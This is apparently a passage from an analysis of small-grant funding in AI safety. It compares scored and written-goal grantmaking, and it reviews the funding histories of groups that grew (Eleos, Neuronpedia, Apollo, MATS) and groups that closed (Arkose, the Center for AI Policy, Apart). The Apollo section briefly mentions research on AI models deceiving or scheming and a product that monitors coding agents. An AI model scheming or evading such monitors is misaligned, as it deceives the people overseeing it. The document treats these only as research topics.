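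He believes this inexperience matters because grantmakers in AI governance get so little feedback. A malaria funder can track malaria rates and gradually learn which methods work. Someone who funds a paper on AI policy may never find out whether it made a catastrophe less likely, and so can spend years in the job without improving.

Green-Lowe wants funders to hire experienced grantmakers from elsewhere and to score applications against published criteria. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Funders could still overrule the score if they explained why in writing. The rejection letters his group received from Open Philanthropy and Longview contained no scores or benchmarks. The LTFF did score applications,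 from −5 to +5, and at one point required an average of 2.9, but he objects that each score was just one manager's overall impression.

The grantmakers Green-Lowe spoke to disagreed. One LTFF manager told him that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe answered with examples of foundations that publish theirs. The manager also said the LTFF deliberately used people with different principles. A grantmaker elsewhere worried that applicants would game any target, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe proposes scoring the quality of the meetings too. That would help, but somebody would have to judge quality, which would bring back much of the subjectivity he wants to remove.

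His census shows who makes the decisions but doesn't measure how well those decisions turn out. Manifund and the LTFF deliberately looked for people close to the work, and they could be right that a working researcher spots a promising alignment group sooner than a career foundation officer. Neither side has compared the results. The LTFF could run a first test by checking whether the grants its managers scored highest did better than those that only just passed. The test would be crude because it would cover only projects the managers already liked.

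### Keeping the failures in the report

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, has proposed a more direct way to deal with selective reporting. He complains that donors, especially in AI governance, estimate what a grant will achieve and then never check. One grantee told a client of his that its project had succeeded because it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, the grantee said that only 20% of them had been even partly implemented.

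Lewars wants donors and grantees to agree on a handful of written goals before a grant is paid. The grantee gives each goal a probability, and once a year both sides record which goals the grantee met and which it missed. He developed such a plan with a climate advocacy group in 2025. The plan listed a 60% chance of protecting tax credits for geothermal and nuclear power through at least 2029, and a 25% chance of defending a loan programme at the Department of Energy. A written list makes it harder for a grantee to pursue many goals and later report only the one or two it met.

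The probabilities make this compatible with hits-based giving. A group that gives eight independent goals a 25% chance each should expect to meet about two. It would meet none about one time in ten, so that result would be disappointing but not strong evidence that it had overstated its chances. If 20 such groups met only five of their combined 160 goals, when they should have met about 40, the donor would know that applicants had been overstating their chances.

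Lewars sells this kind of advice, and his examples come from policy work, where a bill either passes or doesn't. Alignment research rarely has such clear tests, but a small group can still honestly compare its results with its plan, as Timaeus did when it closed out its second Manifund grant. But it hadn't estimated the odds of success for any of its four projects in advance, so a donor can't tell whether the mixed results were better or worse than Timaeus expected.

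## Organizations that grew

The best-known groups have grown, but small first grants may not have started all of them. Some that small funders count as successes already had the backing of a large institution.

The table lists the earliest documented funding for seven groups, who funded them next, and whether a small grant came first. Timaeus, which is not in the table, started with a small grant.

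| Group | Earliest documented money | Later funders | In 2026 | Did a small grant come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleos AI | $7,200 to its founder, October 2023, from a Manifund regrantor | Macroscopic Ventures, Longview | About four staff, studying AI welfare | Yes, but before the organization existed |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023, from a Manifund regrantor | LTFF, SFF and others | Open-source interpretability tools | Yes |
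| ChinaTalk | $38,000, from September 2023, from two Manifund regrantors | Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving | Five full-time staff, covering China and technology | Yes |
| PIBBSS | $305,000, late 2021, from the LTFF | At least one Manifund regrantor | Research fellowships and other programmes | Probably first, but not small |
| Apollo Research | About $1.5 million, 2023, from Open Philanthropy | SFF, Manifund regrantors, venture investors | About 36 staff, now a company | No |
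| Ought | Two larger funders, before the LTFF's $10,000 | LTFF | Its product Elicit is a separate company | No |
| MATS | $195,000, November 2021, from Open Philanthropy | LTFF, more from Open Philanthropy | Research training | No |

### Eleos AI

Rob Long is a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. By 2023 he had a doctorate from New York University and had led a research group on digital minds at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He had just released a report on AI consciousness and was applying for jobs.

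Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, had shared a house with Long for a couple of months that year. Long told him about experiments that needed access to the most advanced models but was reluctant to bother his contacts at the AI companies. Becker thought this was absurd and that Long should have been asking himself whether to start a research group as soon as possible.

In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long proposed to spend five weeks writing a research strategy and working on empirical projects. Becker based the grant on the time he wanted to free up for Long, who was spending about 20 hours a week on interviews, articles and job applications, or 100 hours over five weeks. Becker rounded this up to 120 hours and paid $60 an hour, or $7,200. He doubted that Long needed the money, but thought people should be paid for important work and hoped to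 encourage future grantees.

Long used the time to finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether an AI system's statements about itself could be evidence of its moral status. He later called the grant "absolutely clutch". A year after receiving it, he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. According to Manifund, Eleos carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Such an evaluation looks for signs that a model has experiences or preferences that might matter morally.

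Eleos remains small. It had three people when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Long for a podcast in November 2025, and four employees the following June, according to Built In's *Eleos AI Research*. That month it was advertising for another research scientist. It has also evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent Anthropic model, according to *Dillon Plunkett*, MATS's mentor profile of Eleos's chief scientist.

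Eleos counts as established because it has paid staff, two major funders and published work. It is debatable whether Becker's $7,200 was its first grant, and someone else must have given Eleos its first money after Long founded it in 2024. Manifund names Macroscopic and Longview as later funders but doesn't say who came first. If one of them did, Eleos would strictly count as starting with a large funder. But Becker was already urging Long towards a research group in 2023, so his grant is more closely linked to Eleos than an ordinary stipend would be.

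Eleos studies whether AI systems could be harmed, so it also isn't quite an alignment group. But it thinks research on their wellbeing may matter for safety too.

### Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom

In July 2023 Austin Chen, a Manifund regrantor, gave Johnny Lin $2,500 for Neuronpedia, which Lin described at the time as an AI safety game. Lin had applied through an open call. Chen's other small grants from the same call included $500 each for an app called Solar4Africa and a robotic limb.

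Lin turned Neuronpedia from a game into open-source infrastructure for interpretability research. Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic use it. Its later funders include the LTFF, SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants programme.

Joseph Bloom, the independent researcher mentioned earlier who now leads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, received his grant in the same month. His library, SAE Lens, helps researchers train and study sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret more easily. He also worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a collection of these autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Bloom and Lin had separate grants but later built tools together.

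Manifund now credits Bloom's $25,000 to Chen and another regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch. When it announced the grant in 2023, it also thanked Dylan Mavrides, a donor whose own $25,000 brought the project up to its funding minimum. Manifund's 2026 list of hits leaves Mavrides out. The omission may be an innocent simplification, but it matters to anyone assessing what regrantors achieved with their own budgets.

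Judging by the titles of their applications, neither man became known for the work he first proposed. Lin proposed a game, and Bloom a study of "trajectory models and agent simulators". A donor who checked each project against its original plan might have judged both to be failures. This is a problem for the written goals Lewars recommends, although a grantee could reasonably agree on new goals with the donor when a project changes direction.

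Neuronpedia started with the least money of any group here, $2,500 that Manifund states was its first funding. That doesn't pay a software developer for long, and other funders, and presumably Lin himself, paid for nearly everything that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Manifund gives neither the amounts of those later grants nor a headcount, so Neuronpedia meets the criteria for funders and published work, but it is unclear whether it has the paid staff needed to count as established. Small grants have continued, including $7,000 that Manifund records from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, in August 2025 for SAE Lens and other Decode Research projects.

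### ChinaTalk

ChinaTalk, which covers China and technology, is the group here whose funding best fits the definition of a first grant. In 2023 Jordan Schneider was running it part-time on $35,000 a year and supporting himself by consulting. Becker and Evan Hubinger, another regrantor, gave it $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024, slightly more than its annual budget. Manifund says this was ChinaTalk's first outside funding and that it let Schneider spend less time consulting.

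ChinaTalk already existed when it received its small first grant, and the large funders came afterwards. It now has five full-time staff and three institutional funders, including Coefficient Giving. It reported on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it.

ChinaTalk is a media organization, so its growth is weak evidence about whether $38,000 is enough to start a good alignment research group. Two researchers with a new theory usually can't show a donor anything comparable to a journalist's audience and several years of articles. ChinaTalk's reporting may well still help people who make AI policy.

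### PIBBSS

PIBBSS began as a summer fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks that brought people from fields such as biology and the social sciences into alignment research. It is now called Principles of Intelligence. In late 2021 the LTFF gave it $305,000 through Effective Altruism Switzerland.

Hubinger, who was helping to choose the LTFF's grants at the time, evaluated the application. He explains in the fund's report for that period, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, that the main attraction was the mentors who had agreed to take part. His main worry was that fellows with little background in AI safety might leave the field afterwards. He thought the fellowship was worth funding anyway, partly to find out how many would stay.

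The report calls PIBBSS a new programme, so the $305,000 grant was probably its first substantial funding. The grant was twice the usual ceiling for a first grant and seven times the LTFF's average, so PIBBSS, if it is a success, is an example of a small-grant fund succeeding with an unusually large grant.

PIBBSS is still operating. According to Manifund, the regrantor Gavin Leech gave $25,000 towards its general programmes in December 2025. But for an organization of this kind, growth is a poor measure of what the LTFF's grant achieved. The LTFF paid partly to learn whether people from other disciplines would stay in alignment research. The size of PIBBSS's staff wouldn't show that, but checking what the 2022 fellows are doing now would.

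### Apollo Research

Apollo Research doesn't qualify as a small-grant success, as explained earlier, but its history is still useful because Apollo has been unusually open about who paid for what and has since become a company.

Apollo Research launched in London in May 2023 with eight people, initial funding and an estimated first-year shortfall of $1.4 million. It planned to test AI models for deception and develop better ways to see what goes on inside them. On Manifund's *Apollo Research* page, it told donors it had raised about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 in speculation grants from SFF, and less than $200,000 from everyone else. Open Philanthropy lists its grant as "Startup Funding" on its own *Apollo Research* page.

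This was enough to pay the existing team for about a year, but Apollo wanted to hire three more people. It had run into a problem Manifund calls "funder chicken". Several funders liked Apollo so much that they assumed somebody else had already covered its costs, or gave less because they expected others to give more.

Three regrantors then agreed to contribute to Apollo. One of them, Tristan Hume, had met its founders, Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, and thought their published work had helped Anthropic's interpretability research. He also liked that Apollo would be in London, where it could hire talented people who would have trouble getting an American visa. Some donors worried that Apollo would grow too fast. Apollo replied that many of its people had worked together before and that it could pause hiring.

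The regrantors' $335,000 was about 13% or 14% of Apollo's early money. Apollo put the full cost of an employee at $200,000 a year, so the regrants would have paid for the three new positions for a little under seven months. The money was useful and may have let Apollo hire sooner, but it was not the grant that started the organization. Most of it arrived in two payments of $200,000 and $100,000. Smaller payments continued well after 2023, and all the payments Manifund lists total about $339,000.

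Before all of this, in July 2022, the LTFF gave Hobbhahn a much smaller grant of $30,103 for nine months of independent research alongside his PhD. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* page, written by the same grantmakers, lists the founding of Apollo among the grant's outcomes.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says the LTFF chose him for his posts on alignment and his place in a selective German scholarship programme. The fund's explanation doesn't mention any plan for an organization.

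If Becker's $7,200 counts as Eleos's first grant, the $30,103 should probably count as Apollo's, since both grants funded a future founder's research about a year before he started an organization. The case for Eleos is stronger because Becker had a research group in mind.

When Apollo launched, its founders said they might eventually set up a company, though they worried about the incentives and would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropy or public money. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had handled its legal and financial affairs, and becoming a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public mission written into its legal purpose. Apollo argued that demand for its work was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet.

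The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, and Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Apollo has reserved two board seats for independent directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, holds the first, and the second will exist only once the board grows from three members to six. Philanthropy still pays for part of the governance and research work.

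Apollo hasn't said how much it raised. Manifund guesses about $20 million and infers that its own regrant to Apollo earned roughly a tenfold return in impact. That estimate has the same weakness as the one for Timaeus, and it also relies on a guess about the amount raised. The investors also bought shares in a new company, while the donors had paid for the nonprofit's work and own no shares in the company.

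Apollo's new company hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, then bought it at that value. The sale price, which Apollo hasn't published, would show what the saleable part of the early donor-funded work was worth. It would leave out everything Apollo gave away in published papers, which may be the more valuable part. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, for example on developing the science of evaluations.

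In July 2026 Apollo Research listed 36 staff, one outside director and three advisers. Only three of the eight people named at the launch were still listed. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a shift from testing current models for scheming to studying whether and how scheming will arise in future ones. It also covers Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks harmful actions, and plans for a Washington office. On 16 November Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators will spend four months examining training, evaluations and the use of models inside the company.

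### Ought and Elicit

The nonprofit Ought tried to apply ideas from alignment research to practical tools. The LTFF gave it $10,000 in 2018 and another $50,000 in spring 2019. Its best-known product is Elicit, an AI assistant that helps people search and summarize scientific papers. Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation in 2023. Ought remains a nonprofit and now sponsors the Epistemics Fund on Lightcone Commons.

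The LTFF's own explanation rules out Ought as an example of a small grant followed by a large success. The fund kept its first grant small because it believed Ought needed suitable people to hire more than it needed money, and it made the grant partly to show future applicants what kind of organization it liked. By the second grant, Ought was getting almost all its money from two other sources and wanted to depend on them less.

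These were sensible reasons for a small fund to give money to an organization that didn't urgently need it. A third funder can protect a nonprofit if one of the first two loses interest. But these reasons aren't evidence that the $60,000 helped Ought start, or that Elicit would be noticeably different today without it.

Apollo and Ought both began as nonprofits with large donors, took some money from small funders early on, and later moved their commercial work into public benefit corporations. A database that recorded only the small grants and each organization's present size would omit the large donors, so the small grants would appear to have had very high returns.

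### MATS and other uncertain beginnings

The first donation to MATS, which Manifund cites as an example of well-timed giving, seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy made three grants for the programme, totalling $195,000, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity working with the Stanford group that started MATS.

The exact order of events is slightly uncertain. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) announced the programme on 5 December and said that a trial had been running for six weeks. The trial must therefore have begun in late October, before the month of the Open Philanthropy grants. The Stanford group already had some general funding, including $60,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lists in *May 2021* (2021), so LTFF money may have helped to cover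 the first few weeks, although the LTFF hadn't given it for MATS.

The LTFF gave $316,000 for the second round of the programme in June 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists the grant as a success for the team and notes that many participants went on to publish at top conferences. Open Philanthropy gave $1,008,127 for the same round, so the LTFF supplied about a quarter of the two funders' combined total. By May 2024 Open Philanthropy was giving $2,381,609 for two further rounds, according to its *AI Safety Support* page.

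If the MATS programme has been valuable, it is good evidence that early money can matter. But it does little to support the case for small-grant funds, because Open Philanthropy's three grants, which averaged $65,000, show that a large funder will sometimes pay for a pilot project itself. EA Funds may still be right that this is rarely practical, and the Stanford group had an advantage because Open Philanthropy already knew it.

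AI Safety Camp, which lets people try out alignment research in teams, can't be included in the table. The LTFF gave it $85,000 in 2021, but the camp had been running since 2018, so its first funder can't be identified from that grant.

By contrast, some other LTFF grants clearly helped start something new, but there is no clear evidence that it grew, and the grant reports were written too early to show what followed. In late 2021 the fund gave David Manheim $70,000, partly to set up an organization in Israel called ALTER. Habryka wrote that he hadn't evaluated this grant in much depth, because the Future of Humanity Institute had wanted to work with Manheim and would have paid him if it could. Earlier that year the fund granted up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge. SFF seemed likely to want to support Krueger too, so the LTFF arranged to get back the first $120,000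 of anything SFF gave him.

A 2022 LTFF grant also shows how far claims of credit can extend. The fund paid $200,000 for Chen and two colleagues to spend four months building Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated the grant, was backing three strong engineers more than the idea. In June 2023 he wrote that he had become more confused about the grant's value, partly because money had become scarcer. By then the team was also experimenting with regranting, through what is now Manifund. If the LTFF gets credit for everything that followed from its grant, it gets some of the credit for Timaeus, and part of that credit also belongs to whoever supported Chen earlier.

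### What the successful groups have in common

Most of the founders had done serious work before their first grant. Long had led a research group, Hobbhahn had published alignment research, Schneider had been running ChinaTalk on a tiny budget, and Bloom had spent six months as an independent researcher. Lin fits this pattern least, since he got his $2,500 for a game he later gave up.

The people choosing the grants often knew the founders, or at least knew their work well. Becker had lived with Long, Hume had met two of Apollo's founders, and Hubinger had mentored the lead founder of Timaeus. This supports Manifund's view that regrantors can spot promising people through their networks. It also means that a founder without such connections was less likely to appear among the successes, however good the idea.

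Four regrantors funded Timaeus, three funded Apollo and two funded ChinaTalk. Their judgements weren't independent, because regrantors can read each other's comments and the three who funded Apollo coordinated. Becker alone funded Eleos and Chen alone funded Neuronpedia, and both groups also turned out well.

Regrantors also often agreed on projects that did not become organizations. In 2023 Abramovitch and Hubinger both funded a $30,000 project by Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple on steering AI models by altering their internal activity. The project did not grow into an organization, though it may still have been worthwhile. Thiergart later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and became a regrantor herself.

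Hubinger's name comes up more than anyone's. He recommended the PIBBSS grant, helped to fund Timaeus, Apollo and ChinaTalk, and was the first mentor at MATS. He may be an exceptionally good judge of new projects, but testing that would also require following his less famous choices, such as the $250,000 he recommended in 2021 for a professor to hire a software engineer to build a library of safe machine learning algorithms. Hubinger warned in Bergal and colleagues' report that the professor had very little experience of managing engineers, and the project's outcome does not appear in any list of successes.

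Timaeus raised more money within months of its first grant, and Eleos attracted large funders within a couple of years of Becker's grant. Treating quick follow-on money as an early sign of success is partly circular, because a group usually needs more than one major funder to count as established. Nearly every established group will therefore have raised more money after its first grant. The later funders also overlap. Macroscopic Ventures has put money into Eleos, ChinaTalk and Apollo, so its support for them doesn't amount to three separate endorsements.

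An early grant can also attract later ones directly. Manifund thinks public comments by Hubinger and Ryan Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise money from SFF. If a regrantor's praise brings in other donors, those donors' money is weaker evidence that the regrantor was right about the group.

These features may still help a donor choose well, and experience probably makes a founder more likely to succeed. But a donor can't confirm this by looking only at successful groups, because the features may be just as common among groups that failed.

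A list of successful groups can't show whether having experienced founders helped them, because the groups that failed may have had experienced founders just as often. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants to new groups, ten of them grow, and eight of those ten have experienced founders. If 72 of the 90 failures also had experienced founders, then experience made no difference, since 10% of the groups with it succeeded (8 of 80) and so did 10% of the others (2 of 20). If only 18 of the failures had experienced founders, the success rates would be 31% with experience (8 of 26) and less than 3% without it (2 of 74).

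## Organizations that closed, stalled or were absorbed

Groups that fail seldom explain why in public, but AI Safety Support, Arkose and the Center for AI Policy did, as did Apart Research when it nearly ran out of money in 2025. Their accounts help explain how groups lose funding. They are much less useful for judging small first grants, because Arkose started with $683,000 and the others didn't say who first funded them.

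| Group | Earliest documented money | Stated cause of the ending or crisis | What survived | Did a small grant come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | Unclear | Ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF; founder burnt out | The charity behind it and the projects it hosted | Unknown |
| Arkose | $683,000, mid-2023, from SFF | No major funder would renew its money | Public lists of papers, jobs and researchers | No |
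| Center for AI Policy | Unclear; volunteers started it in June 2023 | Funding fell by more than half in 2025 | A model bill and a package of internal documents | Unknown |
| Apart Research | Unclear | Lost an LTFF grant it had counted on | The organization itself | Unknown |

AI Safety Support and Arkose helped people enter the field, the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress, and Apart both trains researchers and publishes research. Unlike Timaeus in 2023, none of them was a small team pursuing its own research idea. Research teams may end for different reasons, and perhaps less publicly.

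### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support was for people who wanted to work on alignment but knew nobody who did. Its staff talked newcomers through the field, offered free health coaching, and ran a newsletter and a Slack workspace. The Australian charity behind it also fiscally sponsored other projects.

In 2023 the organization ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application, and the founder announced an indefinite pause. According to the founder, it became clear a few days later that the decision had taken so long because the LTFF was also short of money, and that the fund would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the usual standard.

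This information might have kept the organization going. A few weeks earlier, the founder had talked to a potential donor who could have funded it for a whole year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF hadn't decided. They assumed that the fund had plenty of money, so the delay must mean it had some concern about the project.

The donor's reasoning was sensible, but the shortage had reversed what a long wait meant. Suppose 50 strong groups and 50 weak ones apply to a fund. In a normal year, the fund quickly accepts 45 strong groups and rejects 40 weak ones. That leaves five strong and ten weak, so a group still waiting is probably weak. In a shortage, the fund still rejects 40 weak groups but can afford only 15 strong ones. That leaves 35 strong and ten weak, so a group still waiting is probably strong. The donor needed only a sentence from the LTFF about its finances to know which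 kind of year it was. The founder mostly asked funders for this kind of communication, and thought it would be much easier to provide than faster decisions.

Such a long wait seems to have been unusual for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days by its own count. But a median doesn't show how long the slowest decisions took, and applications that waited because the fund was short of money may have come after that period.

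The delay and the founder's burnout both contributed to the closure. The founder told readers that an offer of funding would no longer help. Even if someone paid for the whole project, it would eventually need to raise money again, and the founder didn't want to be in charge when it did. Money from the hesitant donor might only have postponed the closure by a year. A commenter attributed the closure entirely to money, arguing that people who don't get paid tend to leave. The two explanations are compatible if fundraising caused the burnout, although the founder didn't say that it had.

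The charity kept hosting other people's projects, and Open Philanthropy was still funding MATS through it in May 2024. Open Philanthropy had also given it $146,165 for ARENA, a programme that teaches machine learning skills to people interested in AI safety. An earlier Open Philanthropy grant of $42,000 paid to expand a research group led by Jaime Sevilla. The group became Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and received $646,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round.

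The founder went on to start Ashgro, another fiscal sponsor. In the same 2026 round, Ashgro received grants on behalf of five projects, including AI Safety Camp. Volunteers at AI Safety Quest took over some of the work with newcomers. AI Safety Support's own programmes closed, but it would be misleading to describe the whole organization as closed, because the service that may have lasted best was a less visible one, holding other people's grants.

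### Arkose

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers, in AI safety. Its staff emailed 200 to 500 of them a week, and about 2.3% replied. Those who were interested got a call, 37 minutes long on average, about the risks of advanced AI, research directions close to their own work, and jobs or grants they might apply for. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 people, and only 4% of them had more than one.

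Arkose is a poor test of small first grants because the $683,000 it received from SFF is more than four times the usual ceiling. Its $10,000 speculation grant came later.

Arkose reported that 78% of participants said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. This is 78% of the 52% who filled in a feedback form, or about 126 people. The true share of all participants was between 41%, if nobody else benefited, and 88%, if everyone else did. It is likely to be below 78%, because people who found a call useful are probably more likely to fill in the form.

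The answers also came straight after the call, when people could only guess what they would do next. In an earlier appeal on Manifund, written after 223 calls, the most common estimate, chosen by 42 of 115 respondents, was that the call had brought their involvement forward by one to three months. Only 12 people had answered a second survey six months after their calls. Five of them had applied for new jobs because of Arkose, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done.

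These results aren't obviously weak. If Arkose spent all of its $693,000 on calls, it paid about $2,200 per call, or $5,500 per person who reported a benefit. If the typical benefit was two months of earlier "involvement", each month cost $2,750, far less than an experienced machine learning researcher earns in that time. But the calculation relies on people's guesses about their own futures. A funder who doubted those guesses, or thought the extra months often went on reading, could reasonably have declined to fund Arkose.

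In its earlier appeal, Arkose had listed three ways it could fail: there might be too few people to contact, the field might not need more researchers, or the model might not meet funders' standards even if Arkose carried it out well. There was already some sign of the first problem. Response rates had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after the founder, Vael Gates, handed over to a new director, Victoria Brook. Arkose blamed this partly on having emailed the most promising people first and partly on Brook's working hours, since she lived in Britain and many of the researchers were in America. Participants rated her calls about as highly as Gates's.

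In its last appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000 to keep going for another year. Several funders had told it that it fell just short of their standard. On its Manifund page, one person offered $8,000 if other donors brought it close to its target. By then, Arkose had applied to every major funder of this kind of work and some minor ones. It decided to close rather than redesign its programme around what funders might want, especially since they had given it so little guidance.

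When a reader asked why such good survey results hadn't persuaded anyone, Arkose guessed that funders may have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. Arkose had followed up on people's careers but wouldn't publish individual successes, to protect their privacy, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most.

Arkose expected its lists of papers, opportunities and researchers to stay online with fewer updates. A copy of its site is on a web page under Brook's name. Gates had moved to FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, and has since joined a group called Humans in Control, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Vael Gates*.

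### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked Congress for binding safety laws. It did no alignment research, but this section includes it for comparison because its director has described its loss of funding in unusual detail.

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Much of that team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after half an hour on Zoom. Raising a new employee's salary for a year took about one hour, compared with about 80 hours to recruit that person. CAIP had a full team of ten by January 2025. Green-Lowe published an appeal that May, when CAIP had about a month of money left.

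That year CAIP's income fell by more than half. It needed $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 in the bank. Green-Lowe lists eight funders who turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF and Manifund. None shared specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective route. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money.

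By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP had also written a model law under which private auditors would check the most advanced AI systems and a small government office could block their release. Green-Lowe thought this was a lot for a group that had averaged six full-time staff. A former member of its policy team later wrote that they didn't really know what impact the organization had had.

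The former staff member at first blamed funders for setting too high a standard for advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in roles that didn't suit them, and disagreements about its direction had contributed to two founding members leaving early. Nobody the staff member spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

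At least one of CAIP's earlier funders was still paying for advocacy in 2025, which offers some support for this view. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $772,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 to Encode in its 2025 round, and both also lobby for AI safety laws. This doesn't show that SFF rejected CAIP, because Green-Lowe expected any money from that round to arrive in September or October, and CAIP had closed by then.

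In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Jakub Kraus announced that CAIP was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future" for lack of funding. Its staff left a package of internal documents for anyone who wants to start a similar group.

An alignment research group wouldn't share all of CAIP's problems. Donations to lobbying organizations like CAIP aren't tax-deductible in the United States, and many foundations can't make them. Political work can also backfire by turning one party against a cause, so funders have reason to be more selective about it than about a research paper.

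### Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons on AI safety problems and helps the most promising participants turn their projects into published papers. In 2025 it appealed for $954,800 within 21 days to pay for eight staff and other costs for a year. It said it might have to disband the team without the money.

In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a small donor publicly asked why an apparently successful group had so little in reserve, and wondered whether it had lost a major grant or expanded too quickly. Apart's Manifund page had raised $346 at that point, and Apart would receive none of it unless the total reached $10,000.

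Apart replied at length, and both guesses turned out to be partly right. It had been confident of another LTFF grant because it had done more with the last one than it had promised, and it hadn't realized that the LTFF was short of money. According to Apart, its application was ranked second among all those its grant manager handled, but the fund couldn't afford a grant of that size. Slow decisions elsewhere then left Apart little time to replace the money.

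Apart had many donors, but most of their money was for particular research projects. It couldn't, for example, use a grant for a chatbot study to pay someone to run hackathons. For general costs, it depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF. It complained that Open Philanthropy had never looked closely at its work, and that funders often formed doubts without giving it a chance to answer them.

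Apart also admitted mistakes. It had planned its growth assuming its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and had used good results to predict what funders would do next. It thought it should have kept track of its funders' finances and met them in person more often. It had also relied too little on individual stories. Its Manifund appeal told of an entrepreneur trained in physics and robotics who attended a hackathon in 2024. He joined METR, which tests how capable AI systems are, largely because of that event.

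Apart Research survived, and Manifund's regrantors made it one of the three largest recipients of their 2025 programme. According to Apart's Manifund page, its founder, Esben Kran, became chairman and interim chief executive while looking for a permanent successor. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organization. In a later appeal, Apart said it was working at full capacity and could not take all the qualified applicants. By then, former participants had founded two AI safety organizations, Geodesic Research and Asymmetric Security.

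If donors had given Apart a little less, it would have closed with the same record of work up to that point. Whether a group was still open at the end of 2025 is therefore only a rough measure of how good it was.

### Groups that may only look inactive

A group can disappear from a funder's list because it has changed its name, and someone searching for the old name could easily record it as a failure. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3,247,000 for the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center. That team became METR, which is now much better known than it was. Sevilla's group became Epoch, and PIBBSS now calls itself Principles of Intelligence.

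Absorption can also hide a success. Timaeus merged into Resolution, and the agent foundations team joined later. In a few years, both may be hard to find under their old names. Neither move was a rescue, since both teams went to an organization with far more money.

ALTER, the Israeli organization that David Manheim set up partly with $70,000 from the LTFF, is harder to classify than the groups that closed, though it better fits the idea of a small first grant. Its latest entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is for $60,000 in 2025, plus $22,000 in matching funds, and it doesn't appear in the 2026 round. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, a technical research group, received $140,000 in 2025 and is also missing from the 2026 round. These absences don't show that either group has stalled. Each may have had enough money already, found another funder, applied unsuccessfully,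 or not applied. Checking would require looking at each group's recent papers, staff and accounts, and preferably emailing the people who run it.

Privacy makes such checks harder. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked it not to publish reports on their grants. The fund paid out 327 grants in that time, so roughly one in six may be missing from the public reports. The grants to those 52 grantees averaged only about $27,000, the size a new group or a single researcher is most likely to get.

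### Why groups close

Funders may have looked at these organizations' results, found them weak and withdrawn. Or slow decisions, poor communication and funders' reliance on one another may have ended work that was worth continuing. A closure is fairly good evidence that a group wasn't worth funding if funders mostly close down weak groups, but not if they often close down sound ones by accident.

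AI Safety Support is the clearest example of an accident. The LTFF hadn't rejected it, and the donor mistook a shortage of money for a lack of confidence. CAIP best fits the explanation of weak performance, since one of its own staff came to believe that its mistakes had put funders off. The admission is more convincing because the staff member had reason to prefer another explanation.

Arkose's case falls somewhere between weak results and a misunderstanding by funders. Funders told Arkose that it was nearly good enough, and its evidence was encouraging but thin. The LTFF apparently liked Apart's application but couldn't afford to fund it, so neither explanation applies there. Apart's account of Open Philanthropy fits a misunderstanding better than weak results, but Open Philanthropy may have understood the work and preferred other projects.

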